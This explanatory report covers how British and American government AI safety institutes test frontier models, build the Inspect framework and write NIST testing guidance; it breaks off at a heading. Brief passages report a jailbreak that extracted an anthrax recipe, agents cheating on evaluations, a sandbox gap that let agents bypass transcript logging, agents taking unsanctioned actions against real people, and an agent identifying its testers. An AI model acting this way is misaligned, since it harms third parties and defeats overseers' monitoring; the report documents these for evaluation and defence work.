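# How government AI safety institutes work with outside communities, publish tools and depend on private developers

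## What are government AI safety institutes, and why do they need outsiders?

A government AI safety institute is a small public body whose technical staff test advanced AI systems and develop better ways of testing them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, the month of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Neither institute can license a model, block its release or fine the company that made it. Both rely heavily on people outside government, including the companies whose models they test.

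The British institute (UK AISI) grew out of a Foundation Model Taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The American one, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department. Japan set up its institute in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treated these three as one model of institution and counted four others that fit it less closely, in the EU, Singapore, Canada and France. Singapore had given the role to an existing Digital Trust Centre. Canada had promised C$50 million but published little about its plans, and France put more weight on innovation than the others did. Australia and India have since joined the list. China's status is less clear. A Chinese AI Safety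 Network existed by 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it.

The core of the institutes' work is running evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. In its first published round, in May 2024, UK AISI tested whether leading models could help with cyber-attacks, whether they had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could use to cause harm, whether they could carry out sequences of actions on their own, and how easily users could get round their protections.

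The institutes concentrate on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley defined them as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. That standard rises with each major release, so the tests have to be updated.

In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its public release, while the developer can still fix any problems they find. UK AISI had begun this testing by February 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. At the end of that year, the British and American institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

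Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes four UK AISI experts asking a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused, but it eventually produced a full recipe after they ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts. The effort an attack takes is also part of the result. The same team needed about six hours to extract hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

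Araujo and colleagues sorted the activities of the first wave into three functions:

- Research, mostly empirical and aimed at problems that governments or companies have to decide on. Besides evaluations, UK AISI worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.
- Standards, meaning guidelines and protocols that shape what companies and others do. The US institute's draft guidance of July 2024 on managing the misuse of powerful models is an example.
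- Cooperation, both between government, industry and civil society at home and between institutes abroad.

Evaluations are part of all three, since the same test can be a research result, the basis of a standard and something for two governments to share. The institutes differed in how much evaluation work they did themselves. As of October 2024, only the British institute had published substantial evaluation work. The American institute had detailed plans, and the Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

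### Names and mandates

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government linked the new name to a team on criminal misuse and to closer work with the national security community in its announcement, which the trade body ADS reposted as *UK AI Security Institute established*. The institute continued to test for chemical, biological and cyber risks.

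The American change was less smooth. At the end of May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned name and described a draft press release that left the institute's duties largely unchanged. Within days, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced a different name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) confirmed in a June presentation that CAISI remained inside NIST.

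Much of the technical work survived the move, which Lutnick presented as a break with regulation. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary standards and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its dealings with other countries changed more. Under the statement, CAISI was to examine adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence, and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That second task fits poorly in the 2024 category of cooperation.

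The latest name follows from an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in websites, reports and correspondence. Agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order in full. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines SI as the same set of technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition. In American official documents after that date, "super intelligence" therefore means AI in general, whereas researchers have generally used the word for a machine cleverer than people.

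CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn. The task list on the center's NIST page is almost word for word the list of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The other main difference is that the new list refers to NIST staff in general where the old one named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

### Money and staff

The British institute has much more funding than the American one, though published comparisons disagree about how much more. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (mid-2026) puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times the American institute's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (November 2026) puts the British budget at about eight times the American.

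Most of the gap between those ratios comes from a loan. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press used that figure, while Transformer used about $15 million because it added half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the federal Technology Modernization Fund.

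Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the rate implied by the New York Times' conversions (about $1.33 to the pound). That is a little under six times the $15 million the American center could spend in 2026, and nearly nine times its regular budget of $10 million, which excludes the temporary loan.

Neither ratio includes computing power, and UK AISI has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. The funding gap is also likely to grow. Pinsent Masons reported that the British government pledged the institute £240 million in its 2025 spending review, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million that October. A bill before the US House would give the American center $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks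 the center needs closer to $100 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs at least $84 million.

Staff numbers are less certain. UK AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and by mid-2026 claimed more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, though The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in all. Araujo and colleagues put the US institute at around a dozen people in 2024. Transformer later reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the US center, which would imply about thirty people there if both counts cover the same kinds of employee.

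### Why the institutes work through outsiders

Both institutes would depend on companies even with bigger budgets, because the developer of a closed frontier model controls the computers it runs on. Anyone can query the public version after release, but testing a model before release, or with its safeguards switched off, requires the developer's consent. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws across global networks. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. Other governments had to rely on what UK AISI and Anthropic chose to publish.

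The institutes can test open-weight models without negotiating for access, because developers release these models for anyone to download and run. CAISI could therefore assess GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, without an agreement. To test the closed models that lead the field, the institutes depend on voluntary agreements.

Institutes are also short of experts. According to Araujo and colleagues, the field of safety evaluation began growing quickly in late 2022 and early 2023, inside companies and a few non-profit research groups, before any institute existed. Governments have since been recruiting from that small pool of specialists, competing with employers who pay far more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, raised the same problem with a House committee in the summer of 2026 and proposed bringing specialists in for "tours of duty" instead of whole careers.

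Some well-known researchers have nevertheless taken government posts. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, joined the American institute, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on methods for supervising AI through debate, joined the British one. A few hires of that quality can build a good team, but they cannot cover biology, cybersecurity, persuasion and the statistics of testing all at once, so the institutes also look to outside specialists.

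Most institutes cannot compel anyone, either. Transformer notes that neither developers nor the rest of the federal government has any legal duty to listen to the American center. Araujo and colleagues thought that an institute without regulatory powers could stay small and quick, skip the procedures that a regulator needs, and avoid some of the political fights over a valuable industry. They also thought that government status gave the institutes some leverage, since a company that refused to cooperate might face stricter rules later. This leverage lasts only as long as companies think such rules are likely, and the Commerce Department's attack on regulation in 2025 gave American developers less reason to think so.

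The remaining reason is economic and would hold even if the institutes had ample staff and legal powers. A good testing method is close to what economists call a public good, because once someone publishes it, every developer can use it, including those who paid nothing towards it. The firm that develops it bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so firms left to themselves will tend to produce too few such methods. They may also prefer tests on which their own models do well. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* makes a related argument, that ad hoc consultation and companies' self-reporting cannot replace sustained independent assessment.

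This argument rests more on theory than on measurement. Companies helped to start the field and still publish some of their methods, so the argument holds only if they publish too few, and too few that are comparable across firms. If so, an institute cannot solve the problem alone, because a test becomes a shared method only when other people adopt it. They are more likely to adopt a test that they can inspect, criticise and help to write.

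The EU's AI Office, launched in early 2024, does much of what an institute does. It has a unit for AI safety, plans evaluations of general-purpose models and represents the EU among the institutes. But it is also a regulator under the EU's AI Act, with enforcement powers and a remit over the whole European AI market, so the standards it helps to set feed into binding rules. Those powers address the institutes' inability to compel developers and part of their problem with access, though they do not supply experts. When the Office was only months old, Araujo and colleagues doubted that it had the resources, talent and access to leading companies to work at the forefront of evaluation without partnering with the British and the Americans.

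## What tools have the institutes released, and how does the most used one work?

The institutes' most widely used tool is Inspect, a free software framework that UK AISI wrote for its own evaluations and released to the public in spring 2024. Inspect handles the steps involved in almost every test of a language model: sending questions to the model, running any code it writes, marking its answers and keeping a log. The evaluator supplies the questions and decides what counts as success. UK AISI now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, a company founded by the framework's creator, JJ Allaire. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) lists the software under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it, and still classes it as "beta", meaning its design may change.

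Before shared frameworks existed, each organisation wrote its own version of the same tests. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire blamed this for duplicated work, a lack of peer review and fewer evaluations than people wanted. Separate versions also made scores hard to compare, because small differences in how a question is worded or an answer is marked can change a result.

### How an evaluation runs

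UK AISI's *Inspect*, the project's documentation, uses the word "task" for a complete evaluation. A task joins three components:

- The dataset is a table of samples. Each sample has an input, which is the question, and a target, which is the right answer or some guidance for whoever marks it.
- The solver is the procedure that gets an answer out of the model. The simplest solver sends the question once and collects the reply. Others tell the model to reason step by step, ask it to criticise its first answer, or let it work as an agent that uses tools over many turns.
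- The scorer compares the answer with the target, either by matching text or by asking a model to judge.

In an invented example that uses standard Inspect components, an institute wants to know whether a model can find information hidden in a computer's files. The dataset holds 50 puzzles. The first asks the model to find the code for an office door in a folder of 40 documents. The target is 7391, which appears in a memo inside a compressed archive.

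For the solver, the evaluator picks Inspect's built-in agent, which repeats a loop of reasoning, requesting a tool and reading the result. The evaluator gives the agent one tool, a command line, and a limit of 30 messages so that it cannot run for ever. The scorer marks an answer correct if the target appears anywhere in it. The first puzzle might then go like this:

1. Inspect starts a container, which is a sealed-off environment on a computer, and copies the folder into it.
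2. Inspect sends the model the question, some instructions and a description of the command-line tool.
3. The model asks to list the files. Inspect runs that command inside the container and returns the output.
4. The model searches the documents without success, asks to unpack the archive and reads the memo.
5. The model submits the answer "The door code is 7391."
6. The scorer finds 7391 in the sentence and marks the answer correct.
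7. Inspect writes the messages, commands, outputs and score to a log, which the evaluator can open in a web browser.

Inspect then does the same for the other 49 puzzles. If the model solves 31 of the 50, Inspect logs an accuracy of 62% with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the model could easily score 55% or 69% on another 50 similar puzzles. The evaluator can test another model by changing one name in the command. Inspect has built-in connections to more than 20 model providers.

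Several decisions in this example affect the score without changing the model. The scorer would also pass an answer that listed every four-digit number in the folder. A scorer that required an exact match would fail the correct answer "The door code is 7391". Allowing three attempts would probably raise the score. When answers vary too much for text matching, Inspect's standard model-based scorer has the model under test grade its own answers unless the evaluator names a different grader. Two teams using Inspect can therefore get different results for the same model, and their scores are comparable only if they also use the same task file and settings.

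### Keeping the model contained

The container in step 1 is an example of a sandbox, which limits what an agent's commands can reach. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, explains that the model stays outside the sandbox. The developer's servers usually run the model, the evaluator's machine runs Inspect, and only the commands the model requests run inside the sandbox. UK AISI built its own system because existing ones had gaps. For example, some could run Python code safely but cut the agent off from the internet or the file system, which a realistic test may need.

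The toolkit supports Docker containers for simple tests, Kubernetes for managing large numbers of containers at once, and Proxmox for high-risk work that calls for full virtual machines. Under an accompanying protocol, evaluators decide separately which tools the model gets, how strongly to protect the host computer, and what the model can reach over a network. The door-code puzzle needs one tool, an ordinary container and no network. A realistic hacking test needs more tools and more network access, so the host computer needs stronger protection.

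In 2025 the institute's main worry was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, though it was already considering agents that might attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox. Fixes from October 2026 show that Inspect's protections had weaknesses. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), the developers stopped Docker sandboxes from allowing changes to the host's folders by default, and stopped Inspect from unpacking archives on the host when an agent could control their contents. On 28 October they closed a gap that let an agent's commands bypass the recording of the transcript. Until then, a log could have been incomplete when an evaluator most needed it. A fix does not prove that any agent exploited the gap, but poor containment is a real risk. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned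 action against real people and organisations.

### Inspect Evals and its outside contributors

Inspect Evals, a separate project, is a library of tests that run on Inspect. UK AISI launched it in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Most of the tests are well-known benchmarks that other researchers had published, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Some of these benchmarks had taken a lot of time to set up, but the library lets a user run one with a single command.

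By June 2026 UK AISI was advertising more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives a more precise count: over 120 implementations, containing over 200 tasks. One published benchmark can supply several tasks, so the figure of 200 overstates the variety of evaluations.

For its first year and a half, the library accepted new tests as code. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes volunteer engineers who worked in five-week cohorts, with one technical manager for every five to ten engineers. After a week of induction, each volunteer wrote a plan for converting a published benchmark to Inspect. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan, and later the draft code, before the volunteer submitted a final version. The maintainers wanted tests from credible sources that current models still found hard. They also expected published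 results for at least one frontier model, so they could check whether the converted test produced similar scores.

That process could not keep up. On 8 May 2026 the library stopped accepting code for new tests, because its maintainers found that they could not keep so many tests reliable and compatible in one package. New tests now stay in their authors' own repositories, and the library lists them in a register. The Inspect Evals user guide sets out how an entry gets in:

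1. The author publishes the test on GitHub and submits a short file that describes it and identifies one exact version of the code.
2. Automatic checks confirm that the file is complete, that the repository is public, that the version exists and that nothing in the register has the same name.
3. An AI reviewer, Claude, reads the code. It checks that the test can run and matches its description, and it looks for security problems such as stolen passwords, cryptocurrency mining or model-written code that would run outside a sandbox.
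4. If the AI reviewer blocks the entry, the author can fix the problem or appeal, and a human maintainer can overrule the block. Nobody can overrule the automatic checks.
5. Anyone whom the entry names as a maintainer of the test gets a request to acknowledge it, and the library's staff then merge the entry.

A registered test has therefore passed a check that it runs and that its description is accurate. Nobody has necessarily checked that it measures what its title claims, because the library's guidelines on validity and scoring no longer decide whether a test is accepted. The maintainers plan to publish quality information beside each entry and let users judge, which leaves more of the work to users who may know much less about the tests than the people who wrote them.

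The older tests remain in the library, and outsiders can still repair them. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, a contributor reports the fault, writes a fix and automatic tests for it, and tries the fix on a few samples. If the change could affect scores, the contributor should also raise the test's version number so that nobody compares old and new results by mistake. An AI system reviews the change first, and a human usually follows within a couple of days.

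### The rest of the system

A framework and a library of tests are not enough to run a testing programme. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, argues that every serious evaluation team builds the surrounding infrastructure from scratch and that little of this work gets documented. The Playbook divides that infrastructure into five layers:

- Evaluate covers the test framework itself, which has to give repeatable results across different developers' models.
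- Isolate covers the sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier tests.
- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they query. It lets the organisation audit those queries and control their cost.
- Run is the platform that a researcher works on every day, including a machine, data and computing power.
- Scale covers the supercomputer capacity needed to host the largest open-weight models.

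In the door-code example, a single researcher with a laptop would need only the first two layers. A team testing several unreleased models at once would also need Connect, to track who sent what to which company. The Playbook presents the five layers as a design that organisations can use for "building their own AISI". It links to the code that UK AISI has released and explains the rest. This could save a new institute months of design work, although the Scale layer is of little use without a supercomputer.

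Inspect Scout, which UK AISI built with Meridian Labs, is one of two other tools that deal with the logs. An agent can produce hundreds of pages of text in one attempt, and a score alone does not show whether it failed because the task was too hard, because it refused, or because a program was missing from the sandbox. Scout searches thousands of transcripts at once with small programs called scanners. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives examples that look for refusals, requests to use tools that do not exist, and signs that a model knows it is in a test. The institute recommends reading some transcripts by hand before designing a scanner, then checking its results against human judgements. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists other sources that the tool can read, so teams that do not use Inspect can still use Scout.

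Transect, which the AI Security Institute introduced in October 2026, helps readers follow one agent's work through a long transcript. It points out passages that deserve a closer look and lets readers check an interpretation against the original text.

The optstop package can reduce the cost of testing by deciding when to stop repeating a test. Evaluators usually fix the number of trials in advance. With 200 questions and ten attempts at each, they run 2,000 trials even if the answer was clear after 500. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes how optstop keeps a running estimate of the model's performance and a credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value given the results so far. It stops when the interval is narrow enough or when more data no longer changes it. If neither happens, the test runs to the end. When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, the package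 requires extra data, because a single success may be the most important finding in a test of a dangerous skill.

*Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind optstop, reports that the package removed between 57% and 97% of trials in a design of that size, which would leave between 60 and 860 of the 2,000. UK AISI found no effect on score estimates. However, these were the developers' own tests, on public benchmarks with many repeated trials. UK AISI accepts that the package would save less in designs with less repetition, and the longest agent tests often have little already because each trial costs so much. A cautious user can run optstop on finished results, or alongside a full evaluation, and compare its estimates with the full results before letting it stop any tests early.

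### Dioptra and Project Moonshot

Two other government-backed tools, Dioptra and Project Moonshot, often appear beside Inspect in lists of testing software, but they do different jobs. Neither comes strictly from an institute, since NIST developed Dioptra before it housed the American institute, and Project Moonshot comes from the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority set up.

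Dioptra measures how much deliberate attacks degrade a machine-learning model. For example, a user might slightly alter the pictures shown to a program that recognises road signs, or corrupt part of its training data, then measure how far its accuracy falls and how much of the loss a defence recovers. Users assemble models, data, attacks and defences from interchangeable plug-ins, and the platform stores the settings so that others can repeat the experiment. Dioptra is more useful to an organisation that holds its own model and can tamper with it than to an evaluator who can only send questions to a company's chatbot.

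Project Moonshot, launched in May 2024, is mainly for businesses that build a product on someone else's language model. It combines standard benchmarks with red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers. A Moonshot "recipe" pairs a dataset with a scoring method, much like an Inspect task, and a "cookbook" groups several recipes. Users can work through a web interface without writing code. Inspect requires more programming skill but gives users much finer control over agents, tools and sandboxes.

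American practice fits this division of labour. CAISI says in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* that it runs its evaluations in Inspect, even though its parent agency publishes Dioptra.

Inspect is well maintained. Its developers published eleven versions between 6 and 31 October 2026, some of which added support for newly released models. However, four of the eleven contained changes that could break a user's existing code. Dioptra and Moonshot also have public code repositories, where users can check the date of the latest release and the number of unanswered bug reports before depending on either tool.

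### How much do people use Inspect?

UK AISI reported in June 2026 that more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's code, up from just over 50 in November 2024. It also reported that Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. Apollo cited "features which would take us months to build ourselves", especially secure sandboxes. A staff member at METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations.

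All of this comes from a page that UK AISI wrote to promote its tools, though some of it has support elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* confirms the switch and also gives the arguments against it: a general framework adds complexity, outside maintainers may be slow to add the features Apollo wants, and moving old tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs. Apollo went ahead partly because it saw Inspect as the obvious framework for the field to converge on, so some of Inspect's value comes from the number of other people who use it.

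METR also built a cloud platform called Hawk on top of Inspect, and each release of Hawk is tied to one particular version of the framework, according to METR's developer guide. Anthropic and Hugging Face have also built tools that work with Inspect, according to a list of extensions that UK AISI maintains. Decisions like these are better evidence of Inspect's quality than praise, because an organisation that builds on a poor framework has to deal with the resulting problems itself.

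The statements of support for Inspect Evals are weaker evidence because Arcadia Impact collected them for a funding appeal in autumn 2025, and most came from staff at UK AISI, which was paying for the project. One does contain a checkable fact, that CAISI based its own version of Cybench on the public copy in the library.

Counts of contributors and downloads do not show whether anyone ran a valid test, found something important or changed a decision because of it. A person who corrected one spelling mistake counts as a contributor, as does an engineer who worked on the code for two years. Download counts include automated systems that may install the same package hundreds of times a day. CAISI's work on cheating is more informative. The center had tested too many models on too many benchmarks to read every transcript, so it used Inspect to build a system of AI reviewers that searched for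 agents scoring points by illegitimate means. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that such tools helped the center find and fix cases of cheating in its own evaluations.

### Problems with sharing

A mistake in a shared tool can affect every team that uses it. Until 6 October 2026, two of Inspect's standard scorers gave a perfect mark whenever the correct answer became blank after the software stripped out details such as punctuation. Few questions have answers like that, so the damage was probably small.

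Faults in the tests may matter more. In September 2025, six UK AISI staff and two CAISI staff sent Arcadia detailed feedback on Inspect Evals. Arcadia's summary mentions tests that crashed, badly configured tools, and agents that cheated without anyone noticing. Some tests behaved differently after an update to software they relied on. Users did not trust the tests enough to skip their own checks, so they repeated work the library was meant to save them.

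Shared code also makes agreement between institutes weaker evidence. If the British and American institutes test the same model with the same copy of Cybench, matching results are not fully independent confirmation, because a fault in that copy would skew both results in the same way.

A common argument for open tools is that outsiders can't find the bugs in closed ones, and the public list of Inspect's corrections supports it. But evaluators benefit from a correction only if they install it, and they have reasons to wait. METR's platform keeps Inspect at a fixed version so that jobs do not change unexpectedly. One update in October 2026 changed the order in which some tests present text and images, and Inspect's developers warned that scores might shift as a result. Evaluators who install such an update may be unable to compare their new results with earlier ones.

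Published tests are also less reliable if their questions and answers appear in the internet text that developers use to train models, because a model can then score well from memory. This risk comes from the dataset, which Inspect keeps separate from the solver and scorer. An institute can therefore publish its solver and scorer while keeping its questions private, or write new questions for the same code. Most of the library's benchmarks were public before it adopted them, so their scores deserve some suspicion whatever software produces them.

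Models may also learn to recognise the test environment, and a model that does may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In April 2026 UK AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Publishing the design of a testing system could plausibly make such inferences easier, though the experiment did not measure this.

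A lack of money has already caused trouble. UK AISI's contract with Arcadia for September to November 2025 was worth £53,000. At that rate, a full year would cost about £212,000, or 0.3% of the institute's annual funding. Arcadia had asked for enough to double its capacity from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to three, but the contract paid for only 1.2. It expected to have about two-thirds of the minimum engineering time it needed to answer contributors and fix bugs promptly, and it appealed to private donors for $50,000.

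The donors included Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research and so depends on the same software. He gave $10,000 and wrote that a large funder ought to be providing hundreds of thousands or millions. Funding for some work on Inspect itself has been just as precarious. One full-time contributor appealed on Manifund, the crowdfunding site that Arcadia also used, for another $10,000 to cover the next month. Meridian Labs had based two of its packages on his work.

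The public-good problem affects maintaining tests as well as inventing them, and maintenance attracts less attention than a launch. Under the register of May 2026, each test's author maintains it, which reduces the central team's workload. But academic benchmark authors often move on to other projects, so tests may still go unmaintained, now spread across more places.

Some material is too dangerous to share. A useful test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon needs expert questions and correct answers for scoring, and those answers could help an attacker as much as an evaluator. UK AISI says that it opens its methods and infrastructure "where we can", and it has described its chemistry and biology tests without publishing the full sets of questions. Outside scientists can examine the software that runs these tests, but they have to trust the institute that the questions are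 good.

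## How is official guidance on AI testing written, and who shapes it?

Evaluators who use tools such as Inspect must still choose the tests, interpret the scores and decide what to do about a bad result. Institutes try to influence those choices through written guidance, which is mostly voluntary. The American center publishes its guidance in a numbered series called NIST AI 800, which had reached its fourth document by March 2026.

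### AI 800-1: how comments changed a draft

The first in the series was NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which the US AI Safety Institute released as a draft in July 2024. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden had directed the Commerce Department to write guidelines of this kind. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as, roughly, a large general-purpose model that is, or could easily be modified to be, good at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

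More than 70 experts from companies, universities and civil society sent comments, and several organisations published theirs. SIIA, a software industry trade association, wanted the institute to acknowledge how hard misuse risk is to measure. It also suggested labelling a practice "aspirational" if the institute could offer no technical guidance on it. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, used its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) to ask for a way to report incidents after release and for attention to networks of AI systems, where misuse of one can spread to others. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) accepted the focus on malicious users but called for later guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

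The institute published a second draft on 15 January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes:

- a new appendix on ways of measuring misuse risk;
- two long appendices that apply the guidelines to chemical and biological risks and to cyber-attacks;
- more emphasis on marginal risk, which is the additional risk that a particular model creates;
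- changes to make the advice usable for developers of open models;
- advice for other organisations in the supply chain, such as cloud providers, app stores and third-party evaluators.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what an attacker could already do. If a chatbot explains how to grow a bacterium, and any university textbook has the same explanation, the information could be dangerous but the chatbot adds little risk. Measuring risk this way matters most for open-weight models, since a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. It gives the developer an argument for releasing a model that would look worrying on a test of its abilities alone. It also makes the evaluator's job harder, because the evaluator has to find out what an attacker could achieve without the model.

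The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), sets out seven objectives, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how a company manages it. The institute conceded that current science may not allow developers to meet all of them in full, which is close to what SIIA wanted. The draft still excludes accidental harms, despite MIRI's interest in them.

It is hard to tell which comments changed the guidance. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback. Both groups had a reason to claim success, and others may have asked for the same changes. Commenting also takes staff time, and few small organisations could do it as often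 as GovAI, an Oxford research centre. Schuett, Williams and colleagues at GovAI mention in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that the centre had already answered two other NIST consultations that year.

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order five days after the second draft came out, but the consultation continued, and new comments arrived in March. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, sent one set. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2PD, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) came from specialists in security and public health. In June 2025 the institute became CAISI. A year later, NIST's list of the center's announcements still included no final version of AI 800-1, though developers can use the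 2025 draft.

### AI 800-2: a narrower subject and a less public consultation

CAISI published its next draft for comment, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The draft covers automated benchmarks, which are tests that software runs and marks, like most of those in Inspect Evals. It sets out practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, but leaves out the question of which risks a developer should manage. CAISI asked commenters which practices were well established, which were still emerging, and when another kind of evaluation would be more useful.

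NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says it reflects CAISI's experience of evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations, so developers had some influence on it before the public saw it. That experience is valuable because people who run tests every week know how they go wrong. But everyone else had 60 days to respond to choices CAISI had already made.

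The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a coalition of civil rights and civil society groups, is dated 31 March, the deadline for comments. The coalition praised NIST's attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and hoped that the agency would expand the work.

Outsiders will find it harder to trace how comments influenced AI 800-2 than AI 800-1. For the second draft of AI 800-1, people could comment by email or through regulations.gov, the federal website that normally displays submissions. For AI 800-2, CAISI accepted comments by email and said it did not plan to publish them, although public-records law might require it to disclose them. If a commenter doesn't publish its own letter, people outside government may not know what it asked for.

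This draft had no final version by June 2026 either, but the July 2026 guidance from the international network of institutes, NAAIMES (2026), already refers readers to AI 800-2 for advice on testing agents.

### AI 800-3: what does a score of 60% mean?

Some disagreements about test results come from statistics. AI 800-3, a finished report that CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published in February 2026, tries to make evaluators say exactly what they are measuring. NIST's *New Report* on AI 800-3 distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as a single accuracy figure:

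- Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test.
- Generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the wider population of questions like them.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model answers each question ten times. It always gets the same 60 right and the other 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%, with no uncertainty to report, because another run would give the same result.

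The same 60% is a much less certain estimate of generalized accuracy, because another 100 questions might include more easy ones. The standard error measures how far off such an estimate is likely to be. It equals the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. Sixty scores of 1 and forty scores of 0 have a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. Dividing by √100 gives 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 50% to 70%.

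Counting the 1,000 answers as independent results would understate the standard error, giving only 1.5 points, because nine of the ten runs added no information. To halve the true error, the evaluator would need 400 questions, however many times the model answered each one. Repetition does help when a model is inconsistent. If a second model had a 60% chance of getting any question right on each attempt, its standard error would fall from 4.9 points after one run to 1.5 after ten.

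Whether one model counts as better than another can also depend on the measure. Suppose a third model reliably gets 64 of the original questions right, solving 14 that the first model fails and failing 10 that the first model solves. It is certainly four points better on this test, but its lead on similar questions has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. A buyer whose staff will only ever ask these 100 questions should choose the third model, while a government that wants to know which model is better at chemistry in general would need to test them on more questions.

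CAISI also tried a more complex method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. On results from 22 AI models and three public benchmarks, it gave more precise estimates in many cases. But it requires more assumptions about the questions, and an evaluator can check only some of those assumptions.

The method can expose problems in a test. In GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or the labels may have been wrong.

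### AI 800-4: starting with practitioners

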